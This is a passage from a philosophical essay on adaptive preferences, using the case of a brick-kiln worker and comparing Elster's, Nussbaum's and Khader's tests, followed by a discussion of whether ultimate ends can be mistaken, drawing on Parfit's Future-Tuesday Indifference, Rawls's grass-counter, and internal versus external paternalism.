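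Elster contrasts this with deliberate "character planning", in which a person knows that she can't have something and sets out to want what she can have. Suppose two runners ruin their knees. One takes up swimming and works at enjoying it, while still thinking running is a wonderful sport. The other comes to feel that running was always tedious. Elster suggests that planners typically raise their opinion of what they can have, as the first runner does, while people who adapt unconsciously typically lower their opinion of what they can't have.

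People can also change their preferences by learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country may settle on the country and still prefer it when a flat in the city becomes available. If she instead prefers whichever place she is stuck in at the time, she has probably adapted rather than learned.

### Three tests applied to the same woman

Elster considers a preference suspect because of how it formed. To apply his test to Jayamma, we would need to know whether she once wanted a better job at the kiln and, if so, how she came to stop wanting it. The test doesn't determine whether the resulting preference is bad for her. For example, a singer with a weak voice who unconsciously loses interest in opera has adapted in Elster's sense, and may be better off for it.

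Nussbaum judges a preference by what it is for. She lists central capabilities, which are things every person should be able to do or be, such as living in good health, taking part in politics, and seeking work on equal terms with others. She considers a preference suspect if it leads someone to accept life without one of these. By this test, Jayamma's acceptance of her treatment at the kiln is suspect however it came about.

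One objection is that the list imposes one view of the good life on everyone. Philosophers call a theory perfectionist if it ranks some ways of living above others regardless of what people want. Rosa Terlazzo (2014) discusses this charge in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*. Nussbaum replies in part that the list covers opportunities, which people are free not to use. The kiln should open its better jobs to Jayamma, but she doesn't have to take one.

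The philosopher Serene Khader proposes a third test in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She also starts from a conception of basic flourishing, but keeps it deliberately vague so that people in different cultures could accept it. She considers a preference suspect if it conflicts with the person's flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if they had better conditions and a chance to think it over.

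We don't know enough about Jayamma's history to say which description fits her, and the tests give different results depending on the answer:

| What might be true of Jayamma | Elster | Nussbaum | Khader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She once wanted promotion, lost the desire without noticing, and would want it again if it were possible | Suspect | Suspect | Suspect |
| She never imagined promotion, but would want it if it were possible | Probably not suspect, as she had no desire to lose | Suspect | Suspect |
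| She deliberately taught herself not to want it, but would want it if it were possible | Not suspect | Suspect | Suspect |
| She lost the desire without noticing, and still wouldn't want promotion if it were possible | Suspect | Suspect if she accepts being barred from it | Not suspect |

Khader's test is the most useful of the three to someone who wants to help, because it is based on what Jayamma herself would come to want under better conditions. But like theories of idealised preferences, it requires a prediction. Even if her preferences did change, that wouldn't prove the earlier ones were mistaken. People can adapt to comfort as well as to poverty, and a woman who comes to want a car after moving to a rich suburb hasn't necessarily discovered what she wanted all along. Khader needs her conception of flourishing to explain why Jayamma's change would be an improvement and the other woman's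 may not be.

Replacing satisfaction with capabilities does not solve the problem either. Clark, in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being*, points out that people often cite adaptation as a reason to adopt the capability approach, but that it has serious implications for that approach too. For example, if a development agency asks poor people which capabilities matter most, their answers may reflect what they have learned to do without.

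### Beliefs, choices, desires and values

The phrase "adaptive preference" may cause some of the disagreement, because it covers several things. One proposal is to drop it and ask whether a person has adapted her beliefs, choices, desires or values.

Suppose Jayamma would value a promotion at 20, losing her job would cost her 50, and the foreman will either promote her or dismiss her if she asks. If her chance of success is p, asking is worth

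20p − 50(1 − p) = 70p − 50

so it makes sense to ask only if p is above about 0.71.

She may think the chance of a yes is 0.05 when a new foreman would say yes nine times out of ten. Her *belief* is then wrong. Asking would be worth 13 to her, and she keeps quiet only because she thinks it would be worth −46.5. If the chance really is 0.05, keeping quiet is a sensible *choice* among bad options, and there is nothing wrong with her beliefs or her ends.

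A changed *desire* is different, because she may no longer feel drawn to the better job even though she still thinks it would be good to have. Sen sees nothing puzzling in a person who says she still values something but has learned to be happy without it. He also thinks we limit our desires partly to keep our hopes realistic, so a person can come to want something less as her prospects get worse while her opinion of it stays the same.

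Finally, her *values* may have changed, or they may always have suited her situation. She may think that men ought to have the better jobs, or that a good wife shouldn't want more for herself. Of the four, this is the clearest candidate for a mistaken end.

Jayamma could say "this is how things are" in all four cases, and she would behave the same way at the kiln. As with the workers who save little, an observer can't infer her ends from her behaviour alone. An interviewer could ask what she thinks would happen if she spoke to the foreman, whether she would take the better job if he offered it, and what she wants for her daughter. If she hopes her daughter will earn as much as a man, she probably values equal pay and has only given up on it for herself.

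Sen mentions the common observation that a typical Indian village woman, asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer it by describing how her family is doing. Some anthropologists concluded that the idea of personal welfare doesn't apply in such societies. Sen disagrees, partly because women's perceptions vary within them and can change quickly once women become involved in politics or paid work. Illness and hunger also harm a woman whether or not she has a view about her own welfare. Sen accepts that her family's welfare may really be her goal. But she can achieve that goal without doing well herself, so her devotion to her family doesn't show that she has enough to eat.

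The four categories call for different responses. If Jayamma has a false belief about the foreman, someone can tell her the truth. If she is making a sensible choice among bad options, she needs better options, and following advice to stand up for herself could cost her the job. If she has lost a desire, it may return once the better job is within reach. Reviving it earlier would only frustrate her.

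Trying to change her values is much riskier than checking her beliefs or improving her options. Her marriage, her standing among her neighbours and her pride in having raised her children may all depend on her idea of what makes a good wife. Someone who persuades her that this idea was wrong may damage those things without raising her wages. An outsider may also blame her values when the real obstacle is the foreman. So there is good reason to start with her beliefs and options, and to leave her values alone unless she wants to discuss them.

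This supports a version of the view that preferences about ends deserve more authority than preferences about means. Jayamma's values are harder for an outsider to identify than her beliefs about the foreman, and a mistaken attempt to correct her values does more harm. This doesn't show that her values are correct.

### Is the diagnosis an insult?

People who diagnose adaptive preferences are often educated outsiders, and the people they diagnose are often poor women. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), the philosopher Uma Narayan objects to treating such women as dupes who have completely accepted patriarchal values. She discusses women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who live in seclusion and veil themselves in public. They complained that these practices were uncomfortable and limited their education and movement, but the practices also gave them a sense of propriety and a higher social standing.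 Narayan argues that the women understood the costs and benefits well enough, and were making a compromise within the limits they faced.

Khader accepts much of this. She doesn't think having an adaptive preference makes someone incapable of running her own life. A woman may put up with too little food and still be shrewd about money, and Jayamma raised her children on a brick carrier's wages. Khader therefore wants development workers to talk to people before deciding that their preferences are adaptive, and to treat that diagnosis as a suspicion those people can help confirm or reject.

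Another reply is that rich people adapt too. A lawyer who never gets home before nine may no longer much want to have dinner with his children. It isn't insulting to ask whether he would want to if his firm let him leave at six, and it needn't be insulting to ask a similar question about Jayamma.

Whether the diagnosis of adaptive preferences is insulting also depends on what is done in response. If the council builds the well in the village where few people complain, it gives the villagers' contentment less weight as evidence of how they are doing, but it doesn't force anyone to use the well. Taking a decision away from someone because her preferences are adaptive would be much more serious. Nothing in Sen's argument supports that, and a woman who has had few choices has a particular reason to resent losing another.

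### What happens when options widen

Nussbaum also describes women in a poor part of Andhra Pradesh who had shown little discontent with their conditions before a government programme encouraged them to discuss them. Afterwards they protested to the local authorities and asked for clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Nussbaum thinks the programme challenged entrenched preferences. But someone who thinks welfare consists in getting what one would want with full information can reply that the women would always have preferred clean water to dirty water. On this reading, they learned that they could get clean water by asking, which changed their beliefs and choices but not their ends.

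Randomised experiments provide better evidence, because they compare people whose options widened with similar people whose options didn't. *Do Labor Market Opportunities Affect Young Women's Work and Family Decisions?* (Robert Jensen, 2012) describes an experiment in which recruiters visited randomly chosen Indian villages for three years and helped young women find jobs in call centres and similar businesses. Hardly anyone in the villages had known about these jobs. Women in the chosen villages were less likely than women in other villages to marry or have children during the study. They also said they wanted fewer children and wanted to work more steadily throughout their lives.

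Their stated aims therefore changed, though their ends may have stayed the same. A woman who could earn a good wage gives up more income by leaving work to look after a baby, so she may want fewer children than before even if she cares about children and money as much as she always did.

*On Her Own Account*, by Erica Field and colleagues (2021), describes an experiment closer to Jayamma's situation. The government normally paid women's wages from a public works programme in rural India into an account belonging to the male head of the household. The researchers helped some women open their own accounts, and randomly chose which of them would have their wages paid in directly and be trained to use the account. Women who got the direct payments and training worked more than women who got only an account. In the longer run, they also became more accepting of women working, and their husbands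 thought having a working wife carried less social stigma.

The husbands seem to have changed their beliefs about what the neighbours would think. The women's own values may have changed, since they were saying what they approved of, but a survey answer can't show whether they had come to value women's work more or had valued it all along and now felt safer saying so. Either way, nobody had to argue them out of their values first. The government paid the women their own wages, and they could still hand the money to their husbands.

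## Can an ultimate end be mistaken? Indifference to Tuesdays and other strange aims

Jayamma may have wanted equal pay all along, so her case doesn't show whether a person's ends can be mistaken. In real cases there is almost always another explanation, such as a false belief, a lack of options or a fear of speaking up. Philosophers have therefore invented characters who know the relevant facts, face no pressure and still want something very odd.

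### Four people and a pig

The oldest example is Hume's man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. Hume refused to call him unreasonable. He took the same view of two less famous cases, a man who chooses his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness and a man who prefers what he admits is the lesser good.

Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, imagined a man with *Future-Tuesday Indifference*. The man cares equally about how he will feel on every future day except Tuesdays. He minds pain on a Tuesday as much as anyone once the day arrives, but he never minds the prospect of it. He would therefore choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one next Wednesday. He knows which will hurt more, accepts that he is the one who will suffer, and knows that "Tuesday" is just a conventional name. Parfit considers this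 pattern of concern irrational.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) describes a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and makes a living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls defines a person's good as successfully carrying out a rational plan of life. He accepts that a rational plan for this man would centre on counting grass, and that counting grass is therefore good for him.

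In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss discuss Warren Quinn's example of a man in a peculiar state that makes him turn on any radio he sees switched off. He doesn't do this to hear music or news, or even noise.

Tomasik imagines a pig whose one overriding desire is to be brutally tortured. The torture is agony and gives the pig no pleasure, but the desire grows stronger while the torture lasts.

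### Looking for a hidden belief

Rawls would be surprised to meet the grass-counter and would first look for other explanations. Perhaps the man developed an aversion to people early in life and counts grass to avoid them. If he avoids people because he thinks they will hurt him, counting is a means to safety, and a few harmless colleagues might show him that he doesn't need to count to be safe. His supposed end would then be a mistaken means, like Norma's choice of the yellow box.

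Many strange preferences probably have an explanation of this kind. Parfit points out that someone who chooses the worse of two pains may want to toughen himself for later, strengthen his will or gain wisdom. He may also think he deserves the pain as a penance. Psychologists could study whether pain toughens people, and perhaps whether it makes them wiser, but no study could show whether he deserves it. So even when a preference rests on a belief, facts can't always correct that belief.

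Rawls and Parfit rule out such beliefs in their thought experiments. Rawls asks what follows if the grass-counter really enjoys counting grass and nothing else, and Parfit says that his man's indifference is a "bare fact" about him.

### Drives that may not be ends

The man with the radios seems to have no false beliefs either, but it is doubtful that he has an end. Quinn thought that his state might explain why he turns on radios without giving him any reason to. Smithies and Weiss try to support this by arguing that a person has a reason to do something only if he could rationally conclude, just by reflecting, that he has one. They mean a reason in light of what he knows, which excludes facts he is unaware of, such as a fire in his house. When the radio man reflects, he finds that he doesn't feel like listening, doesn't enjoy turning the knob, and benefits nobody by doing it, and the fact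 that he keeps doing it doesn't count in its favor.

They go further than Quinn's verdict about reasons and argue that the man doesn't even *want* to turn on radios. His behaviour is intentional, since he enters a room because he thinks there are radios in it, and stays out if he thinks they are wired to explosives. But in their view a desire is a disposition to feel attracted to something, or averse to going without it, and he feels neither. Someone who defines desire as a disposition to act would say that he has a desire, but a pointless one. On either view, removing the radios would deprive him of very little.

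A real case may be the urge some people feel to jump when they stand at the edge of a cliff, although they have no wish to die. Parfit thinks this urge can be reasonable if it is a desire to soar through the air, which is worth wanting, but may be irrational otherwise. A friend who grabs such a person's arm is protecting what that person wants, despite the urge to jump.

The same account would say that the pig doesn't want to be tortured. Something drives it towards the torture, but all its feelings oppose being tortured. Tomasik describes an artificial mind in which the signal from the emotional centre has its sign flipped before it reaches the part that controls action. This mind acts as if it wants to suffer. Tomasik compares it to a rigged election and would side mostly with what the voters felt. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an observer couldn't discover the flipped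 sign from behaviour alone and would also need evidence about what happens inside the mind.

Siding with feelings whenever they conflict with action would be a mistake. Tomasik mentions a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. Hunger makes him want to eat, but he is drawn to the calling and can explain what he sees in it. A lack of feeling also doesn't prove that someone has no ends. A severely depressed mother may feel drawn to nothing and still get up to feed her children. If a desire is a disposition to feel, she may still have desires while her illness blocks the feelings.

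### Conflicts with the person's other ends

Parfit's man has ends, and they conflict. Suppose the clinic has no anaesthetist on Tuesdays, so the operation would cause 100 units of pain on a Tuesday and 5 on any other day. On Monday he counts the next day's pain as 0 and books Tuesday. On Tuesday morning the pain is no longer in the future, so he compares 100 today with 5 tomorrow and moves the operation to Wednesday. On Wednesday he compares 5 today with pain next Tuesday, which again counts as 0, and moves it to next Tuesday. If the clinic charges $10 for each change, and he minds pain more than fees, he will pay $20 a week and never have the operation.

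He could avoid the fees by making a booking on Monday that he can't change, but then the staff would have to hold him down on Tuesday. We can see that something has gone wrong without a theory of the good life. A friend who urges him to choose Wednesday can appeal to what he will want on Tuesday.

This makes his mistake similar to one St. Jules describes in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*. St. Jules says people can be wrong about what is best for them because they are misinformed about consequences, unfairly discount attitudes they will have later, or neglect some of what they care about now. Parfit's man discounts what he will feel on Tuesday. In all three kinds of case, a critic can point to something the person does, will or would care about.

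Tomasik explains cravings through a similar conflict. An addict may want another dose without enjoying it, and also wish he didn't want it. Tomasik would let the wish override the craving, or at least compete strongly with it.

A conflict between preferences often doesn't show which one should give way, as with the woman who wants salad in the morning and pizza at lunchtime. Parfit gives the example of someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, where each preference may be sensible by itself. Ordinary trade-offs are also easy to mistake for conflicts. A man who loves his daughter but would let the world end to save his finger has consistently ranked his finger first. We would doubt that he loves her much, but his preferences don't contradict each other.

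This method also finds the fewest mistakes in people who care about very little. The grass-counter has one pleasure, so almost nothing can conflict with it. A woman with a job, two children and a sick father will have conflicting aims every day, but it would be odd to conclude that her ends are more mistaken than his.

### What would survive full information

Idealised preferences, which many theories of welfare count in place of actual ones, offer another test. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces this idea to John Stuart Mill, who ranked one pleasure above another if people acquainted with both preferred it. Sobel's examples include a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, and someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. *Full-information accounts* tie what is good for these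 people to their idealised preferences.

Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) and called it "cognitive psychotherapy". The person first gathers the available facts that could affect a desire. She then repeatedly pictures them, as vividly as she can, at moments when they could make a difference, because a person can hold a belief for years without it affecting a habit. Nobody may praise, scold, reward or threaten her, since only the facts are supposed to change the desire. Brandt calls the desire rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades.

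Suppose the grass-counter avoids people because other children tormented him when he was five. Each time he feels the old dread, he reminds himself that these are different people and most of them are kind. If his interest in grass fades along with the dread, the interest was irrational in Brandt's sense. If no amount of reflection moves the dread, Brandt's definition makes the interest rational, which seems wrong. Vivid thoughts can also destroy a desire without revealing anything bad about its object. A woman who pictured digestion in detail before every meal might lose interest in having dinner with friends, but she wouldn't have learned that those dinners were a mistake.

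Peter Railton defines a person's good as what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of him would want his actual self to want. In his example, a traveller, Lonnie, feels miserable and longs for milk, without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. The informed self has to choose for the actual self because their needs differ. If someone is lost in a strange city, her fully informed self already knows the way but would want her to have a map.

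Lonnie is wrong about a means, and the adviser handles his case well, but choosing between whole ways of life is much harder. In 1994 Sobel, who later defended idealisation against other critics, argued that no one person could have all the information in the right form. Part of what it is like to live in a closed religious community is not knowing the alternatives at first hand, so someone who has already lived as a jazz musician can't find out what that life is like for people born into it. If the adviser tries the lives one after another, the order may affect how each seems. If he forgets each life before trying the next and then recovers all the memories at once, it is unclear why his reaction to that shock should carry authority. He might even see his actual self's limited life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that his actual self would be better off dead.

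Connie Rosati raised a related worry in 1995. People with different characters take in different things, and a person who went through all the experiences needed for full information would end up with a different character. The grass-counter's adviser would need to be capable of enjoying close friendship to know what it is like. If he then recommends friendship, the grass-counter can reasonably reply that the advice suits the adviser's character but may not suit his own.

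David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that our wants make things good for us would first improve, or "idealise", those wants. We change the batteries in a watch because there is a correct time, which the watch is supposed to track. If the time were whatever the watch showed, new batteries would not make the watch more accurate. Idealising a person's wants likewise seems to assume that there is already a right answer for them to track.

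Sobel replies that information makes a desire respond to the option as it really is. Someone who wants to find out which ice cream she likes best will cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order. These precautions make sense even though the best flavour for her depends only on what she likes.

This is a good answer to Enoch, but it limits what idealisation can achieve. On Sobel's account, idealisation is meant to correct people who misunderstand their options, which is close to what Bernheim calls characterisation failure, but Parfit's man understands the operation perfectly. Parfit adds that defenders of idealisation could define "thinking clearly" so that nobody who thinks clearly is indifferent to Tuesdays, but they would then have judged the desire before testing it. They could instead predict that clear thinkers would lose the desire, but this is hard to know, and it wouldn't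 tell us whether someone who kept the desire was irrational.

### Reasons that don't depend on what anyone wants

Chappell's *Parfit's Ethics* describes Parfit as centrally concerned with objectivity in ethics and practical rationality. Parfit held that a desire is irrational if its object is in no respect worth wanting, and more irrational still if the object is worth avoiding. For example, the fact that agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it to mild pain on a Wednesday.

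Derek Parfit thought the clearest mistakes were patterns of concern that draw an arbitrary line. One of his characters gives generously to people in trouble within a mile of his home but nothing to those a quarter of a mile further out, because he really cares less about them. Another cares fully about the next 12 months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now, because he counts the three later weeks as only 1.5 (0.5 × 3).

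Nobody is quite like this, but most people do care less about pain that is further in the future. In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared this bias with indifference to Tuesdays. He said that when people postpone an ordeal knowing that this will make it worse, the delay itself gives them no reason to do so, because later pain is just as painful and just as much theirs.

Parfit's standard is more tolerant than it may sound. He thought that likes and dislikes of physical sensations can't be irrational. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and many can't stand squeaking chalk but don't mind similar squeaks. He also defended whims. Thomas Nagel imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon just because he likes the idea, and Parfit called this an excellent whim. The grass-counter's aim should also meet Parfit's standard, since he enjoys counting.

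The grass-counter might still be missing something. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, distinguishes theories that a good life consists of happiness or fulfilled desires from *objective list theories*, which hold that some things are good for us whether or not we want them. If friendship is on the list, the grass-counter's life lacks something good, but that doesn't make counting grass a mistake.

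A follower of Hume can explain our reaction to the Tuesday case without accepting any of these standards. Hume observed that some desires, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. Nearly everyone has a calm, steady concern for their own future, so we may feel that a man who lacks part of it has made an error, when he has only failed to share our concern. Parfit would answer that the badness of agony gives the man a reason to avoid it, whatever we feel, and neither side can offer a fact that would settle the disagreement.

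The table shows how the characters fare. It also includes a second Tuesday case, in which the man stays indifferent even while he is in pain.

| Character | False belief? | Inconsistent ends? | Would full information remove the preference? | Irrational by Parfit's standard? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hume's man with the finger | No | Not necessarily | Perhaps, if he had never pictured the deaths | Yes |
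| Parfit's man, who minds pain once Tuesday comes | No | Yes | He already has it | Yes |
| A man indifferent to Tuesday pain all week | No | No | He already has it | Yes, if he really suffers |
| Rawls's grass-counter | Only if he is hiding from people | No | Unclear | No |
| Quinn's radio man | No | No | Unclear | Yes, if he wants it at all |
| Tomasik's pig | No | Its drive opposes its feelings | Probably not | Yes |

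### Street's defence of the man who ignores Tuesdays

Sharon Street, who thinks a person's reasons for action depend on that person's own values, defended the man in the second Tuesday case. Chappell summarises and answers her argument in an earlier blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

Street sets Parfit's original case aside because the man's Tuesday self is in conflict with his other selves. They plot to leave the agony to the Tuesday self, who tries to escape it. It is almost as if a different person took over the body once a week, so the case may seem disturbing because one person is mistreating another. Street instead imagines Indy, who is indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. She argues that he seems less irrational once we picture him in detail. He may have the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking over hot coals, who feels the heat but stays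 calm and hardly suffers.

Chappell replies that this Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. He cares about suffering like everyone else, but happens not to suffer on that day. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. As a test, Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. On the Tuesday, a machine will make the experience as bad as it would be on any other day, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, the choice no longer looks reasonable, because the machine will have taken away his usual Tuesday calm.

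A man who was indifferent to Tuesdays as such would be even stranger than Parfit's description suggests. American Samoa and Samoa are neighbours in the Pacific, but their calendars are a day apart. On a Monday in American Samoa, the man would rather be in agony at that moment in Samoa, where it is Tuesday, than suffer a pinprick where he is.

Chappell has shown that Street's monk-like Indy doesn't make this man look reasonable, but not that the man is mistaken by any standard the man accepts. Chappell concludes that genuine indifference to Tuesdays still seems intuitively just as irrational. That intuition is very widely shared, which is some evidence for it, but the man doesn't share it. Street can still hold that if the man's values are coherent, he is strange but not mistaken.

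### Could the person come to accept the verdict?

For someone deciding whether to interfere, this disagreement matters less than whether the man could come to agree that he was wrong. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe separates two questions. The first is whether the standard comes from the person's own values, as they would be if she were more coherent or had imagined her options more fully, or from society or a moral theory. The second is whether she could recognise the standard's authority by deliberating. Paternalism is *internal* when the standard comes from her own values and she could recognise its authority, and *external* if either condition fails.

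Ben-Moshe's main example is Mr. R., a 42-year-old rider who is paralysed from the neck down after a fall and, a few days later, asks the doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. A junior doctor who wants to refuse can say that she is defending the values he has long lived by. She could not say this if she gave blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks religious beliefs are mistaken.

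Ben-Moshe argues that paternalism about ends is easier to justify when its standard is internal to the person's point of view, and notes that people defend means paternalism in almost the same words, as respect for what someone "really" wants. It may therefore be better to stop distinguishing between correcting means and correcting ends, and to ask instead whether the standard is internal to the person's point of view.

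This scheme handles the Tuesday cases better. Parfit's original man could reach the verdict by remembering how last Tuesday felt. Someone coherently indifferent to Tuesdays could not, so anyone who moved his operation to Wednesday would be imposing an outside standard, even if it was the right one. The scheme fits the pig less well, because although the suffering is entirely the pig's own, a pig can't deliberate about whether its feelings should count for more than its drive.

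Internal standards are also easy to claim but hard to check. Mr. R. was healthy when he made his earlier statement, so he was only guessing what being paralysed would be like. Ben-Moshe accepts that if Mr. R. talks it through over an extended period and still wants to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really values. Where the law resembles the Ontario court's ruling, the doctors would have to respect a competent refusal anyway.

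Agreement after the event isn't enough, because things other than reasons can produce it. Ben-Moshe mentions being hit on the head with a hammer. St. Jules adapts a gentler example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines being married to Sam and devoted to his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him stop caring about all of these and want only to read about science. Suppose that, on any measure of satisfaction, his life would be worth 60 to him without the pill and 80 with it. After taking it, he wouldn't want to go back.

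St. Jules thinks it would still be worse for the grass-counter to take the pill if he now prefers not to. The new desires will exist only if he takes it, so refusing it doesn't frustrate them. By contrast, Parfit's man will care about pain on Tuesday whatever he decides on Monday. The pill would replace one end with another, and the grass-counter's later satisfaction wouldn't show that the first was mistaken. Rawls leaves open whether counting grass would be good for the man if such a pill existed. He says it is good for him if there is no feasible way to alter his condition, and a pill that made him love company would be one.

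### Rare mistakes and invisible mistakes

It is generally easier to show that a person has chosen the wrong means than the wrong end. Lonnie would agree that dehydration matters if someone explained it to him, because he wants to feel better. To convince the grass-counter that he has wasted his life, a critic would need a standard that the grass-counter has no reason to accept.

This comparison makes the difference look neater than it is. Suppose a woman gives her savings to a fund meant to prevent famines 200 years from now. Her choice is a means, but nobody alive will see whether it worked, and experts predicting the result must rely on disputed assumptions. We could show Parfit's man what is wrong with his plans much more quickly, using a calendar and the clinic's bills. Still, the woman and her critics would all accept some future fact about famines as relevant. Critics of the coherent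 man who ignores Tuesdays may agree with him on every fact, past and future, and still disagree with him.

It is hard to show that an end is mistaken, but the thought experiments don't support the conclusion that mistaken ends are rare. Parfit says that few actual desires may be irrational in the way he describes, and Tomasik says that few living creatures have strongly perverse preferences. But if Parfit is right that it is a mistake to care less about pain because it is further away, almost everyone makes that mistake. How common mistaken ends are depends on the same disputed standards we would need to identify them.

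Either conclusion would give outsiders a reason to hold back. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 have a mistaken end, and a perceptive critic notices 80 percent of these mistakes but wrongly suspects 20 percent of the others. She will rightly suspect 40 people and wrongly suspect 190, so if she acts on her suspicions she will be wrong about five times out of six. Now suppose that 500 people have a mistaken end, and critics can't tell them apart from the rest. A critic who picks someone to correct will be right half the time, but only by luck.

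If mistaken ends are rare, a woman can pursue hers without much worry. But if they are common and outsiders just can't see them, she has good reason to doubt her own, and may want to spend a month living differently or ask a blunt friend what he thinks she is missing. She can take his criticism seriously without giving him the right to choose for her.
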